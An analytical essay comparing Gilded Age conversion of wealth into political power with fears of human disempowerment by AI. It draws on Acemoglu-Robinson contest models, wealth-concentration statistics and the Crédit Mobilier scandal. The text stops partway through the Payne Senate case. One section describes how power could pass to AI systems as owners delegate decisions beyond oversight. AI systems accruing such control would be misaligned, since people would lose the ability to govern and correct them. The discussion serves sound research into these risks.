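# What past episodes of wealth becoming political power imply for human disempowerment by AI

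## Wealth, political power and the fear of disempowerment by AI

Wealth has always bought some political influence. People with large fortunes, and the companies they own, pay for election campaigns, hire lobbyists, fight laws in court and buy newspapers. Conversion here means the process by which private wealth becomes influence over laws, officials, courts or public opinion. Societies have tried many countermeasures, meaning laws, rules or institutions intended to slow, limit or undo conversion. Some of them, such as the income tax and the secret ballot, are now so ordinary that few people remember they were introduced for this purpose.

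Over about fifty years, the United States went through a surge in the conversion of wealth into political power and then a reaction against it. The Gilded Age, from about 1870 to 1900, brought fast industrial growth, great fortunes and open corruption. In the Progressive Era, from about 1900 to 1920, Congress and the states passed many laws to curb the power of corporations and of party machines, the local organisations that traded jobs and favours for votes. Some writers on artificial intelligence now expect a much larger Gilded Age and doubt that a Progressive Era would follow it. They fear that automation will enrich the owners of AI while everyone else loses economic leverage, the bargaining power people have because others need their work, taxes or military service. The result would be disempowerment, in which most people lose real influence over the economy, the state and culture.

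### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this fear. Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe imagined a sudden event, such as a terrorist attack with a new weapon or a takeover by a rogue system. The paper describes how humans could lose power without a coup and without any AI system seeking power.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has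 stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it "because we have never seen its absence". The closest example is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar revenue. Its rulers have less need of taxes from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

AI would then end the dependence of governments and employers on people's work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. A technology that can do nearly all mental work would leave them few other jobs. Income would stop flowing mainly to workers, governments would draw their revenue from AI profits, and automated police and armies would no longer include people who might refuse an order. Citizens would keep the vote, but a government would risk less by ignoring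 them. Firms and states would find it hard to opt out, because those that insisted on human workers and judgement would fall behind competitors that did not.

Companies that gain from replacing people have a reason to spend part of the gain on influencing policy and public opinion. If they succeed, their economic power grows, which pays for more influence. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to sway both governments and popular attitudes. They also doubt that one part of society can make up for people's loss of influence in another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would no longer be poor, but they would depend on a state that did not depend on them. The loss of influence eventually becomes effectively irreversible, and in the worst version people cannot get land, energy or food because richer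 automated buyers outbid them.

This argument is conceptual, with citations for many of its links but no estimate of how fast the loop would run. Kulveit and colleagues list "historical analysis of similar dynamics in past technological transitions" among the work still to do. The conversion of wealth into political power is the natural place to start, since it doesn't require AI. The American record of that conversion is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the thesis, because if wealth and power simply compounded each other, the reforms of the Progressive Era should have been impossible. A defender of the thesis could reply that the farmers and workers who pressed for those reforms still had economic leverage, and that their successors may not.

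### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, raises a narrower form of the worry. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, treats concentrated economic power as a danger separate from unemployment and from inequality as such. He describes a concentration of wealth so large that "a small group of people effectively controls government policy with their influence", while ordinary citizens have no say because they lack economic leverage. His argument assumes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the whole population. He imagines AI companies, chip makers and related firms taking in about $3 trillion a year, with a market value of about $30 trillion and personal fortunes "well into the trillions".

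Amodei worries that AI wealth has already begun to turn into political power. His evidence is that spending on data centres now accounts for much of American growth, that technology companies hesitate to criticise the government, and that the government has backed extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI. This evidence is fairly weak. A company may keep quiet because it fears the government, in which case the government has power over the company. A government may also oppose regulation because it wants growth or believes regulation is harmful. Showing that wealth had become political power would require an example of a policy that money changed.

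Amodei is also an interested party, though on this subject his interest would seem to favour saying less. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported that he told a podcast power had concentrated in companies like his "almost overnight, almost by accident". He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The defences he proposes include progressive taxation and a revival of the kind of philanthropy practised by the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller and the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie. The tax is a countermeasure in the sense defined above, while the philanthropy depends on the goodwill of the people whose power is the problem.

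The economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that if AI had arrived in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, which had steeply progressive taxes and robust antitrust policy, the country would very likely have contained the damage. Instead, it is arriving when a handful of billionaires already have enormous wealth and influence. Today's concentration of wealth therefore matters, regardless of how much AI adds to it.

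### How today's fortunes compare

Amodei measures the concentration of wealth by comparing the largest fortune with GDP. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, equivalent to about $600 billion today. Elon Musk, who controls the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote.

That figure has since changed a lot. According to MarketWatch's *Elon Musk is now richer than any American ever* (2026), Musk's fortune peaked at $1.32 trillion in June 2026, after SpaceX sold shares to the public. It fell below $700 billion in August and stood at $1.02 trillion in October. The October figure was about 3.1% of GDP, compared with 2.3% for Rockefeller's $900 million in 1913. By November 25, Musk's fortune was $816.9 billion on the Forbes list and $813 billion on Bloomberg's, or about 2.5% of GDP, according to International Business Times'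 *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026). Estimates for Rockefeller also vary. Mahoning Matters' *Elon Musk's bold $10 trillion goal* puts his peak at only 1.5% of GDP, citing Bloomberg.

A deeper problem with measuring a fortune against GDP, which Amodei concedes in a footnote, is that wealth is a stock, everything a person owns on a given day, while GDP is a flow, what a country produces in a year. The comparison can be very misleading. News outlets called Musk richer than Sweden because his fortune exceeded the country's GDP of $760.5 billion, but it was roughly 40% of Sweden's national wealth of about $3.2 trillion (The Point, 2026).

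Amodei defends the GDP ratio as a reasonable benchmark, since national wealth is harder to measure. But over a century, the increase in concentration looks much larger measured against GDP than against total wealth. Krugman's *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses* used both measures to compare the five richest Americans of 1918 with the fifteen richest of 2025, a larger group because the population had more than tripled. Their combined fortunes rose from 2.51% of GDP to 8.54%, more than a threefold increase, but from 0.77% of total American wealth to 1.65%, a little more than double. The results differ because total wealth has grown faster than GDP. Krugman's percentages imply that it equalled a little over three years of GDP in 1918 and more than five in 2025. When houses and shares rise in price for everyone who owns them, the ratio to GDP shows more concentration at the top even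 if the richest hold the same share of household wealth. The share of wealth is also closer to the political question, because it compares a fortune with the private resources that other people could use to oppose it.

On that measure, Musk no longer leads Rockefeller. Calculated Risk (2026), in *Fed's Flow of Funds*, quotes the Federal Reserve's figure for the net worth of American households and nonprofits, $181.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. Yicai (2026) reported further gains of $0.8 trillion and $12.8 trillion in the first two quarters of 2026. Together these come to about $195 trillion, leaving out any change in the last quarter of 2025, and Musk's November fortune was about 0.4% of that. Rockefeller's fortune was 1.5% to 2.3% of GDP, which the 1918 ratio of wealth to output converts to between 0.5% and 0.7% of wealth. The arithmetic is rough, but Krugman himself wrote in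 July 2025, in an essay on the Stone Center's site (Stone Center, 2025), that Rockefeller was probably richer.

So Amodei's statement that concentration has already reached "historically unprecedented levels" is doubtful for the single largest fortune but holds for the small group at the very top. The economist Gabriel Zucman estimated that four families, the Rockefellers, Carnegies, Fricks and Bakers, held 0.85% of US wealth in 1913 (Common Dreams, 2023). By his figures, reported in Quartz, the modern equivalent, the top 0.00001%, held 0.1% in 1982, 1.2% in 2023 and 1.8% in 2024, when the group consisted of 19 households.

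The richest 1% as a whole, by contrast, hold a smaller share of U.S. wealth now than in 1929, when their share peaked at nearly 50%, according to CBS News' *Rockefeller became the first billionaire over a century ago*. Federal Reserve data, which start only in 1989, put it at 22.5% in 1990 and 31.9% at the end of 2025 (CT Mirror, 2026). The newest figure is 32.5%, the highest in that series, while the poorer half of the country holds 2.3%, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026).

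None of these ratios measures political power. Musk's fortune roughly halved between June and August 2026, but his influence is unlikely to have halved too.

### Two different fears

Disempowerment can refer to two outcomes that call for different remedies. Most people could lose power to the few who own AI, as in past oligarchies, or all people, including the owners, could lose power to AI systems.

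Amodei's passage on wealth is about oligarchy, and he discusses AI systems seizing control elsewhere in his essay. Kulveit and colleagues cover both risks. They say that debate often focuses on a small group of people gaining power, and add that much of that power may pass to the AI systems themselves. Automated work could become too fast and complex for anyone to oversee, and competition would push owners to delegate more and more decisions. Owners might keep legal title to their companies but lose real control of them. Oligarchy could also lead to control by AI, if a small group first shut out the public and then handed its own decisions to machines.

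A wealth tax or a ban on company donations moves power from some people to others, so it does little good if no person is making the decisions. Conversely, an AI system that reliably obeys its owner resolves the fear that machines will take control, but it doesn't reduce the fear that owners will gain too much power, and may increase it.

Past episodes are direct evidence only about people losing power to owners. Every contest of the Gilded Age had people on both sides. Rockefeller needed clerks, lawyers, refinery hands and friendly senators, and any of them could quit, testify or change sides. The nearest thing to a precedent for owners losing power is the decline of England's landed aristocrats, an example Kulveit and colleagues take from an essay by Millidge. The aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, which suggests that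 owning the old kind of capital is poor protection when something more productive arrives. But the entrepreneurs and the workers they depended on were human.

### The United States from 1865 to 1920

Writers disagree about when the Gilded Age ended. Some, including Krugman, extend it to the First World War, which is why comparisons with it sometimes use figures for 1913.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
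| 1865 | The Civil War ends. |
| 1869 | Two companies complete the first transcontinental railroad, with federal land grants and loans. |
| 1870 | Rockefeller and his partners incorporate Standard Oil in Ohio. |
| 1872 | The press exposes the Crédit Mobilier affair, in which congressmen had received cheap shares in a railroad construction company. |
| 1877 | Railroad strikes spread across the country, and federal troops help to end them. |
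| 1883 | The Pendleton Act requires competitive examinations for some federal jobs. |
| 1887 | Congress creates the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads. |
| 1888 | Massachusetts becomes the first state to adopt the secret ballot, and most others follow within a decade. |
| 1890 | Congress passes the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law. |
| 1894–95 | Congress passes an income tax, and the Supreme Court strikes it down. |
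| 1896 | William McKinley wins the presidency with heavy financial support from corporations. |
| 1901 | The banker J. P. Morgan buys Carnegie's steel company; Theodore Roosevelt becomes president. |
| 1907 | The Tillman Act bans corporate donations to federal campaigns. |
| 1911 | The Supreme Court orders the break-up of Standard Oil. |
| 1913 | Constitutional amendments permit a federal income tax and give voters the direct election of senators. |
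| 1914 | Congress passes the Clayton Act, a second antitrust law, and creates the Federal Trade Commission. |
| 1916 | Congress enacts the modern estate tax. |
| 1920 | The Nineteenth Amendment bars states from denying women the vote. |

Corruption and reform overlapped. Several of the best-known countermeasures date from the Gilded Age itself, and a law could take years to have any effect. The reforms also didn't shrink the fortunes at once. CBS News recalls that on September 29, 1916, five years after the Supreme Court broke up Rockefeller's Standard Oil, newspapers reported on their front pages that a surge in its stock had probably made him the first American billionaire. The share of the richest 1% didn't peak until nine years after the Progressive Era ended. If the reforms weakened great wealth politically, they must have done so mostly by means other than making the rich poorer.

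### Three measures

Episodes as different as a railroad scandal and a modern lobbying campaign are easier to compare if we ask the same questions about each: how long wealth took to become political power, how much was gained, and how long the gains lasted.

The lag is the number of years between the making of a fortune or an industry and the first policy gain traceable to it. For a reform, the lag runs from the first serious demand to a working law. A gain might be a subsidy, a tax that a court struck down or a bill that never reached a vote. These have no common unit, so the size of a gain is often a rough estimate of what the winner would otherwise have paid. Duration is the time until the gain was reversed or lapsed.

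The income tax shows how the measures work and where they are uncertain. The tax of 1894 took 2% of incomes above $4,000. When the Supreme Court struck it down the next year, people with high incomes gained whatever they would have paid, and the gain lasted 18 years, until the amendment of 1913. The lag of the reform is harder to measure because it depends on the starting date. It is 19 years from the law of 1894, or 33 from 1880, when the Greenback Party put a graduated income tax in its platform.

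Wealth counts as converted into political power only when it gives influence over laws, officials, courts or public opinion. Angelo recounts that in November 1883 the railroad companies of the United States and Canada divided the continent into four time zones, and people reset their clocks. The companies exercised private power on a large scale, but they did so without going through the government, so this does not count as conversion.

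The surviving evidence distorts the measures in two ways. Quiet favours often leave no record, while scandals do, so the first gain that historians can trace may come well after the first real one, which would make the measured lag too long. Historians also write more about attempts that succeeded than about money wasted on losing candidates, which makes the conversion of wealth into political power look more reliable than it was.

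For AI, the gap between how long wealth takes to become policy and how long a countermeasure takes to arrive may matter more than either lag alone. Musk's fortune nearly tripled in the 18 months to October 2026, by MarketWatch's figures. If owners can turn wealth on that scale into policy within a few years, while a countermeasure still takes two or three decades, they have a long time to entrench their gains.

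## Models of how wealth buys power in a democracy

In a democracy, the rich often win when their interests clash with everyone else's, even though they are few and have one vote each. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) presents a mathematical model of why. It distinguishes de jure power, which comes from formal rules such as the right to vote, from de facto power, which comes from money, weapons or organisation. When a reform gives ordinary people more de jure power, the rich can respond by buying more de facto power. In the simplest version of the model, they buy exactly enough to cancel the reform's effect.

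### Why an elite may spend more under democracy

The model has a small elite of M landowners and a large number of citizens. In each period, every landowner decides how much to spend on lobbying, bribes or hired force. A dollar buys φ units of power, so if the landowners spend S in total, the elite's power is φS. The citizens' power is partly random, because nobody can predict how well a large crowd will organise. The random part is ω, and in a democracy the vote adds a fixed amount, b. The side with more power sets labour market policy for the period and decides whether the next period will be democratic. Landowners want to hold wages down, and citizens want competitive pay.

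The elite wins if φS is at least ω + b. Let F(x) be the probability that ω is no greater than x, and let W be what winning is worth to one landowner. The elite then wins with probability F(φS − b), and each landowner goes on spending until his last dollar brings him exactly one dollar of expected benefit:

φ × f(φS − b) × W = 1

Here f is the slope of F, which measures how much one more unit of power raises the chance of winning. Without democracy the condition is the same except that b drops out:

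φ × f(φS) × W = 1

Since φ and W are the same in both equations, f must have the same value in both. The landowners always stop spending at a point where f is falling, because if it were rising, the next dollar would be worth more than the last. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that f has a single peak, so it has the required value at only one such point. This means that φS − b under democracy equals φS without it. The landowners spend b/φ more in a democracy and win just as often. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

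In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 version, citizens can also spend money, but they choose not to because each would pay the full cost of a contribution and receive a tiny part of the gain.

The main historical illustration is the American South after the Civil War. Slavery ended and freed slaves gained the vote, but large plantations, low wages and the repression of labour survived. Southern income per head stayed at about half the national average until the 1940s. Acemoglu and Robinson don't present this as a test of the model, and it fits only in part. Southern landowners used intimidation and violence, and also took the vote away again. The model allows an elite to win one contest for power and then change the rules, but this is weaker evidence that money can outweigh a vote people still have.

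### A worked example

Suppose that ω follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so that weak opposition is common and very strong opposition is rare. The chance that ω exceeds x is then e^(−x/m), and f(x) is that chance divided by m. Write G for φW, the value of winning to one landowner multiplied by the power each dollar buys. The landowner's condition becomes

(G/m) × e^(−x/m) = 1, where x = φS − b

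so e^(−x/m), the chance that the elite loses, is m/G. The elite wins with probability 1 − m/G, and b has disappeared. If m is 1 and G is 4, the elite wins 75% of the time. Halving the citizens' average strength raises this to 87.5%, and so does doubling G.

The vote does have one indirect effect, which helps the elite. Landowners must spend more in a democracy, so they gain more from winning today if it helps them avoid one. Acemoglu and Robinson show that each landowner saves b/(φM) in each period without democracy. With ten landowners who value the next period at 90% of the present one, a bonus of 1 raises G from 4 to 4.09 and the elite's chance of winning from 75% to 75.6%.

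The formula holds only if G is greater than m, since otherwise the first dollar would not pay for itself even without democracy. It can also fail because the exponential distribution never falls below zero, so in a democracy the elite must spend more than b/φ to have any chance of winning. A landowner who expects the others to give nothing may decide that his own contribution would be wasted. If all landowners think this way, nobody spends, the citizens always win and democracy becomes permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson find that this can happen when the bonus is large, and that the outcome may then depend on what members of the elite expect of one another.

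A single-period example with ten landowners, m = 1 and G = 4 shows how large the bonus b must be to stop the elite from spending. If b is below about 1.6, one landowner would gain by paying for a whole campaign alone, so the elite always spends. If b is between 1.6 and 28.6, the elite may spend heavily or not at all, depending on expectations. Above 28.6, each landowner's share of the bill exceeds his expected gain, so the elite spends nothing. A democratic advantage may therefore achieve nothing unless it is very large.

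### Fewer and richer owners

Each landowner's contribution helps all the others, but he counts only the benefit to himself. This free-riding makes the elite less likely to win, and the problem gets worse as the elite grows. Suppose the total prize is 40, in the same units as G, and the landowners have equal shares. A single owner wins 97.5% of the time. Five owners have a G of 8 each and win 87.5% of the time, ten have a G of 4 and win 75% of the time, and twenty have a G of 2 and win half the time. With forty, nobody spends anything.

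This is the model's clearest reason to worry about AI fortunes, since the same total wealth is more dangerous in fewer hands. But Acemoglu and Robinson note that the result isn't general. Under other assumptions, a larger group may raise more money because it has more members, even though each gives less.

The model also assumes that every member of the elite wants the same policy. If owners compete or disagree about politics, much of their political spending might cancel out.

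### Limits on money and captured democracy

The cancellation is exact only if the cost of influence rises linearly, the vote adds a fixed amount to citizens' strength, and a dollar buys as much power in a democracy as outside it. Acemoglu and Robinson drop the last assumption in one variant, since a democracy may make it harder to bribe politicians or hire thugs. If a dollar buys half as much power under democracy, and the value of winning stays the same, G falls from 4 to 2 and the elite's chance falls from 75% to 50%. Democracy then tends to last once it has begun.

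In another variant, an elite that wins in a democracy can't get everything it wants at once, because undoing earlier reforms takes time. This delay makes the elite less likely to win under democracy, but it gives an elite that already rules undemocratically a stronger reason to prevent democracy.

In the most troubling variant, which Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy, overthrowing a democracy takes more power than controlling its economic policy. The elite often has enough power to control policy but not to overthrow the democracy, so elections continue while policy follows the elite's wishes. Amodei fears a similar outcome from AI fortunes.

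The elite may even get its preferred policy more often in a democracy than in a dictatorship. Its last dollar is more likely to tip a democracy into dictatorship than to save an existing dictatorship, which already has a margin of safety. The elite therefore spends more in a democracy and wins more policy fights as a result. In the example, suppose that three of the four units of G come from controlling policy and one from choosing the regime, and that changing the regime takes an extra 0.5 units of power. The elite then gets its policy about 78% of the time in a democracy and 72% of the time in a dictatorship. The result requires f to fall everywhere, as it does in the exponential case for any positive strength. Citizens must also value democracy for other benefits, such as better public services, or they would have no reason to keep it.

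The model suggests that reformers should make money less effective in politics or reduce what the elite gains by winning, preferably while extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast the South in 1865 with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which both strengthened Parliament and ended trading monopolies and other privileges.

The model is less suited to taxes on the rich. A steep tax gives the rich more to gain from repeal, so in the model they would spend more. In reality the tax would also leave them with less to spend, but the model omits that effect because landowners spend according to what is at stake and their wealth never limits them. A billionaire and a millionaire with the same stake in a law would spend the same amount in the model. It therefore explains how a small group with a lot to gain can defeat a majority, but it explains little about the effect of wealth itself.

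### Automation and the concentration of wealth

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, addresses two things that are assumed in the contest model, how much the owners have and how few of them there are. Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers to run them, so as capital accumulated, its return fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%.

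Whether this continues depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms switch between machines and workers when their relative prices change. In the standard formula, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to capital per worker raised to the power 1 − 1/σ. Suppose capital's share starts at 40%. Doubling capital per worker would cut the share to 25% if σ is 0.5, but raise it to about 49% if σ is 2. With σ at 2, a sixteenfold increase would raise it to 73%. Most estimates put σ below 1. Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to push it above 1, after which capital's share would climb towards 100%.

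Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1%. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme.

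In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He accepts that capital's share may rise, perhaps to 70%, but thinks 100% would require one of two extreme assumptions: that machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or that capital keeps accumulating forever. Capital can keep accumulating only if the return on new capital always exceeds depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value each year as better models appear. If savers want another 3%, new investment must return 33% a year, however much capital already exists.

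The depreciation argument is weaker than it looks, because hardware becomes obsolete when its replacement does more for the same money, which makes the next round of investment more attractive. Albrecht's stronger objection is that Trammell and Patel skip the long middle period in which workers still matter. Séb Krier, another critic, makes a related point in ICLE's *Brian Albrecht Quoted in The New Yorker on the Economics of A.I*, that AI won't necessarily replace people just because it does something more cheaply. Trammell and Patel reply in a footnote that automation need not replace every performer, as long as most spending doesn't shift towards human work. Whether owners receive 70% or 100% of national income matters less for politics than for economic theory, because at 70% they already have an enormous amount at stake in policy.

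Albrecht argues that the features that let capital accumulate also let it escape taxes. If savers require a certain after-tax return, taxing capital reduces investment and therefore wages. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still save less. This is a serious objection while most people live on wages. In a fully automated economy there would be few wages left to lower, and the main drawback would be slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept. Albrecht judges the tax by its effect on wages, but someone worried about political power might accept lower wages in exchange for less concentrated ownership.

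Other critics, such as Zvi Mowshowitz in *Dos Capital*, reject the whole framing. He points out that Trammell and Patel assume humans will keep owning the capital, property rights will survive, and a working government will be able to collect taxes. He doesn't consider inequality a problem in itself, but agrees that people are often right to fear it because wealth leads to power.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation, because people's power may rest on their ability to cause destruction even if no one needs their work. Jan Kulveit, of *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered in a comment that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines. If such threats did work, he added, rulers would have a reason to want fewer people at large. His reply is persuasive. In terms of the contest model, automation would probably reduce m, since strikes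 and the refusal of soldiers to obey are part of the citizens' strength. (The "intelligence curse" is a related argument that likens governments living off AI to those living off oil.)

### How fast a group's share could grow

Compound growth gives a rough idea of how fast wealth could concentrate. The richest 1% of Americans now hold 32.5% of household wealth. The calculation assumes that the same families stay in this group, and that their wealth grows faster than everyone else's, which grows by 5% a year.

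| Extra growth per year | Share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 36.8% | 41.3% | 45.9% | 39 |
| 5 points | 43.4% | 55.0% | 66.0% | 16 |
| 10 points | 54.5% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 8 |

The 5-point gap is in line with *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), which draws on research into household returns and uses a standard deviation of about five percentage points a year. But the paper also assumes that a household's advantage fades, so that on average 92% of it remains a year later. If the 5-point lead in the table shrank at that rate, the share of the top 1% would level off at about 46% and never reach half. How long owners' advantages last therefore matters more than their initial size.

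In Wossnig's simulation without redistribution, inequality stabilises with the richest 1% holding about 24% of wealth. It doesn't keep rising because poorer households replace some rich ones that die out, and because wage earners keep buying shares. Full automation would threaten this share buying by removing wages, and Trammell and Patel expect family trusts and longer lives to make rich households less likely to be replaced. A wealth tax in the simulation cuts the Gini coefficient from 0.63 to 0.15, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is maximum inequality. However, the simulated households follow fixed rules for saving, so the simulation doesn't test Albrecht's claim that households would respond to the tax by saving less.

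### The missing numbers

For capture to last in these models, owners must be few and agree on what they want, democracy must do little to weaken the power of money, and the owners' advantages in saving and investing must persist. We can investigate whether these conditions hold, but the models don't determine the sizes of φ, m or G. I chose the values in the example for convenience.

Political spending alone can't reveal them either. Companies and rich people spend little on politics compared with what is at stake, but that doesn't mean money has little influence. In the example with ten landowners and a bonus of 1, total spending is only 6% of the prize, yet the elite wins three contests out of four. The landowners spend little because they free-ride on each other, and they still usually win because the opposition is weak.

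The contest model also doesn't specify how long a period lasts. It could be a year or a generation, so we can't use a 75% chance of winning each contest to estimate how long someone with a new fortune would take to win their first one.

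## How Gilded Age fortunes became political power, with dates

We have to use dated events instead to estimate how quickly wealth became political power. According to Klein, America's 4,000 millionaires held 20% of the country's wealth by 1890. In five episodes, some of these people or their companies tried to turn money into influence, and left enough testimony, letters or accounts for historians to trace the money at least part of the way.

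They used several channels. Businessmen sold politicians cheap shares, kept well-connected lawyers on retainer, supported party machines, paid for election campaigns, or took office themselves. (Companies also won a good deal in the courts.)

### Shares for congressmen

In 1862 Congress chartered the Union Pacific to build a railroad west across the plains, and promised it public land and a loan of government bonds as it finished each stretch. Investors still thought the project too risky. In 1864 Congress doubled the land grant and let the company issue its own bonds, secured by a mortgage that ranked ahead of the government's, so private bondholders would be repaid first if the railroad went bankrupt.

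The men who ran the Union Pacific also owned a construction company, Crédit Mobilier of America, so they could have the railroad overpay for construction and keep the excess. In the main contract, made on August 16, 1867, Oakes Ames, a businessman and Massachusetts congressman, agreed to build 667 miles of railroad at $42,000 to $96,000 a mile, or $47 million in total. He passed the job to trustees, who would divide the profit among Crédit Mobilier's shareholders. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Credit Mobilier Investigation* (1873) called any excessive profit a fraud on the government, because the managers were paying themselves with mortgages that took priority over the public's claim on the railroad.

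That December, Ames began selling shares to members of Congress at their face value of $100. Insiders thought the shares were worth at least twice that, and within two months three or four times that. Some buyers never paid anything. William Kelley of Pennsylvania agreed to take ten shares for $1,047, including interest, and Ames held them for him. By June 1868 the dividends had brought in $1,376, so Ames deducted the price and gave Kelley a cheque for the remaining $329. The committee found that James Garfield, a future president, had received the same sum in the same way.

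Winning favor in Congress this way cost little compared with the construction contract. Ames had 343 shares to distribute. Even if congressmen had bought all of them at a quarter of their value, the discount would have come to about $103,000, or 0.2% of the contract.

Ames believed the railroad already had everything it needed from Congress, and he wanted to stop Congress from taking any of it back. On December 9, 1867, a Wisconsin congressman introduced a bill to regulate the railroad's rates. "We want more friends in this Congress," Ames wrote to Henry McComb, a fellow investor. He reasoned that men need no urging to look after their own property.

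It is hard to say whether the shares changed what Congress did. The House committee could not find that they had affected the official conduct of the sitting members it cleared, and Ames had mostly chosen men who already supported the railroad, so the shares may not have changed their votes. But the committee also observed that a member with money at stake could do more by privately persuading colleagues than by casting his own vote, and private persuasion leaves no record. Congress did not create a railroad regulator until 1887, though there were many other reasons for the delay.

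The scheme came to light because the insiders quarreled. McComb sued in 1868, claiming that the company owed him more shares. The New York *Sun* published an exposé on September 4, 1872, nearly five years after the first sales. It was full of errors but right about the essentials, according to HistoryNet. The committee recommended expelling Ames and James Brooks, a New York Democrat who sat on the railroad's board as a government representative and had put his Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name. The House only censured the two men, and the Senate took no action when its own committee recommended expelling a senator, according to American Heritage.

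The railroad owners' fortune came from policy that Congress made in 1862 and 1864, and they then spent a little of that fortune to protect the policy. According to Stanford University's summary of *Railroaded*, by the historian Richard White, dependence on public money drew the western railroads into politics, which fits the fact that an industry living on government grants has a reason to lobby before it is rich.

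### Railroads against railroads

Collis Huntington was one of four Sacramento merchants who controlled the Central Pacific, which built the western half of the first transcontinental railroad. He handled the company's borrowing and lobbying in the East and exchanged letters with his partners in California. White's research draws on those letters, and Stanford University's online notes to *Railroaded* cite them. They are unusually good evidence because Huntington was writing privately to men who knew what he was doing. However, he had a reason to exaggerate his successes, since his partners were sharing the cost.

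White calls the politics of this period "retail corruption". In a passage reproduced in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The New Gilded Age* (2015), he explains that companies before the 1890s found it hard to influence elections, so they tried to influence people already in office. They cultivated "friends" with favours and financial information, and offered bribes when necessary. Financial tips suited both sides because a congressman could profit by buying the right bond at the right time, and nobody could point to a payment.

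Sam Ward, the most celebrated Washington lobbyist of the 1870s, traded information at his famous dinner parties and came through the period's scandals untouched (Jacob, 2010). He did not deal in railroad shares. Companies could also gain influence respectably by retaining lawyers who were politicians, since legal fees are an ordinary business expense. In Nebraska's 1894 Senate contest, William Jennings Bryan lost to John Thurston, the Union Pacific's lead counsel (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, *William Jennings Bryan's 1894 U. S. Senate Campaign and American Politics*), and a railroad with its own lawyer in the Senate had less need to bribe a senator.

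Railroads often needed political friends to fight other railroads. Tom Scott, who ran the Pennsylvania Railroad, spent much of the 1870s seeking federal support for the Texas and Pacific, a southern route to California. Huntington wanted that route for his own Southern Pacific. In his 2009 lecture *Corporations, Corruption, and the Modern Lobby*, White describes how the two men built rival networks of political friends, and argues that corporations took over the political process to compete with each other. Scott never got his subsidy. How much Huntington contributed to that is uncertain, because the Crédit Mobilier scandal and the financial panic of 1873 had already made railroad subsidies unpopular.

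The rivalry between Huntington and Scott fits poorly with the contest model, in which every member of the elite wants the same policy. The two men spent money to defeat each other, and taxpayers were spared a subsidy at least partly as a result. The public gained little else from the rivalry, and politicians got used to taking money, which they did from both sides.

Payments for protection also make it harder to tell who had power over whom. In the late 1880s and early 1890s, according to Croly's *Marcus Alonzo Hanna, His Life and Work* (1912), large corporations in closely divided states regularly gave money to the local machines of both parties. Some wanted favours, and others wanted legislators to leave them alone. A legislator could threaten a company with a hostile bill and wait for a contribution, in which case the payment shows the legislator's power at least as much as the company's.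 Adding up what businesses paid will therefore overstate what they controlled. Amodei's evidence about technology companies that avoid criticising the government raises the same doubt about who has power over whom.

A company didn't have to be well run to succeed politically either, and friends in Washington could keep a badly run one alive. The Nation's *Trains in Vain* summarizes White's account of the transcontinental railroads as a story of incompetence and corruption rewarded.

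### Henry Payne's seat in the Senate

Until 1913 state legislatures elected US senators, so anyone who wanted to buy a seat had to win over only a few dozen legislators, not the voters. In January 1884 the Democrats in Ohio's legislature dropped their sitting senator, George Pendleton, the namesake of the 1883 civil service law. They chose Henry Payne, a wealthy Cleveland lawyer and businessman whose son Oliver was a leading figure in Standard Oil.

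Accusations of bribery followed. One, described in the U.S. Senate's *The Election Case of Henry B. Payne of Ohio (1886)*, was that Oliver Payne had said his father's election cost him $100,000. After Republicans regained the legislature, Ohio investigators questioned 55 witnesses, but the state prosecuted nobody. The legislature sent the testimony to the U.S. Senate and asked it to investigate.

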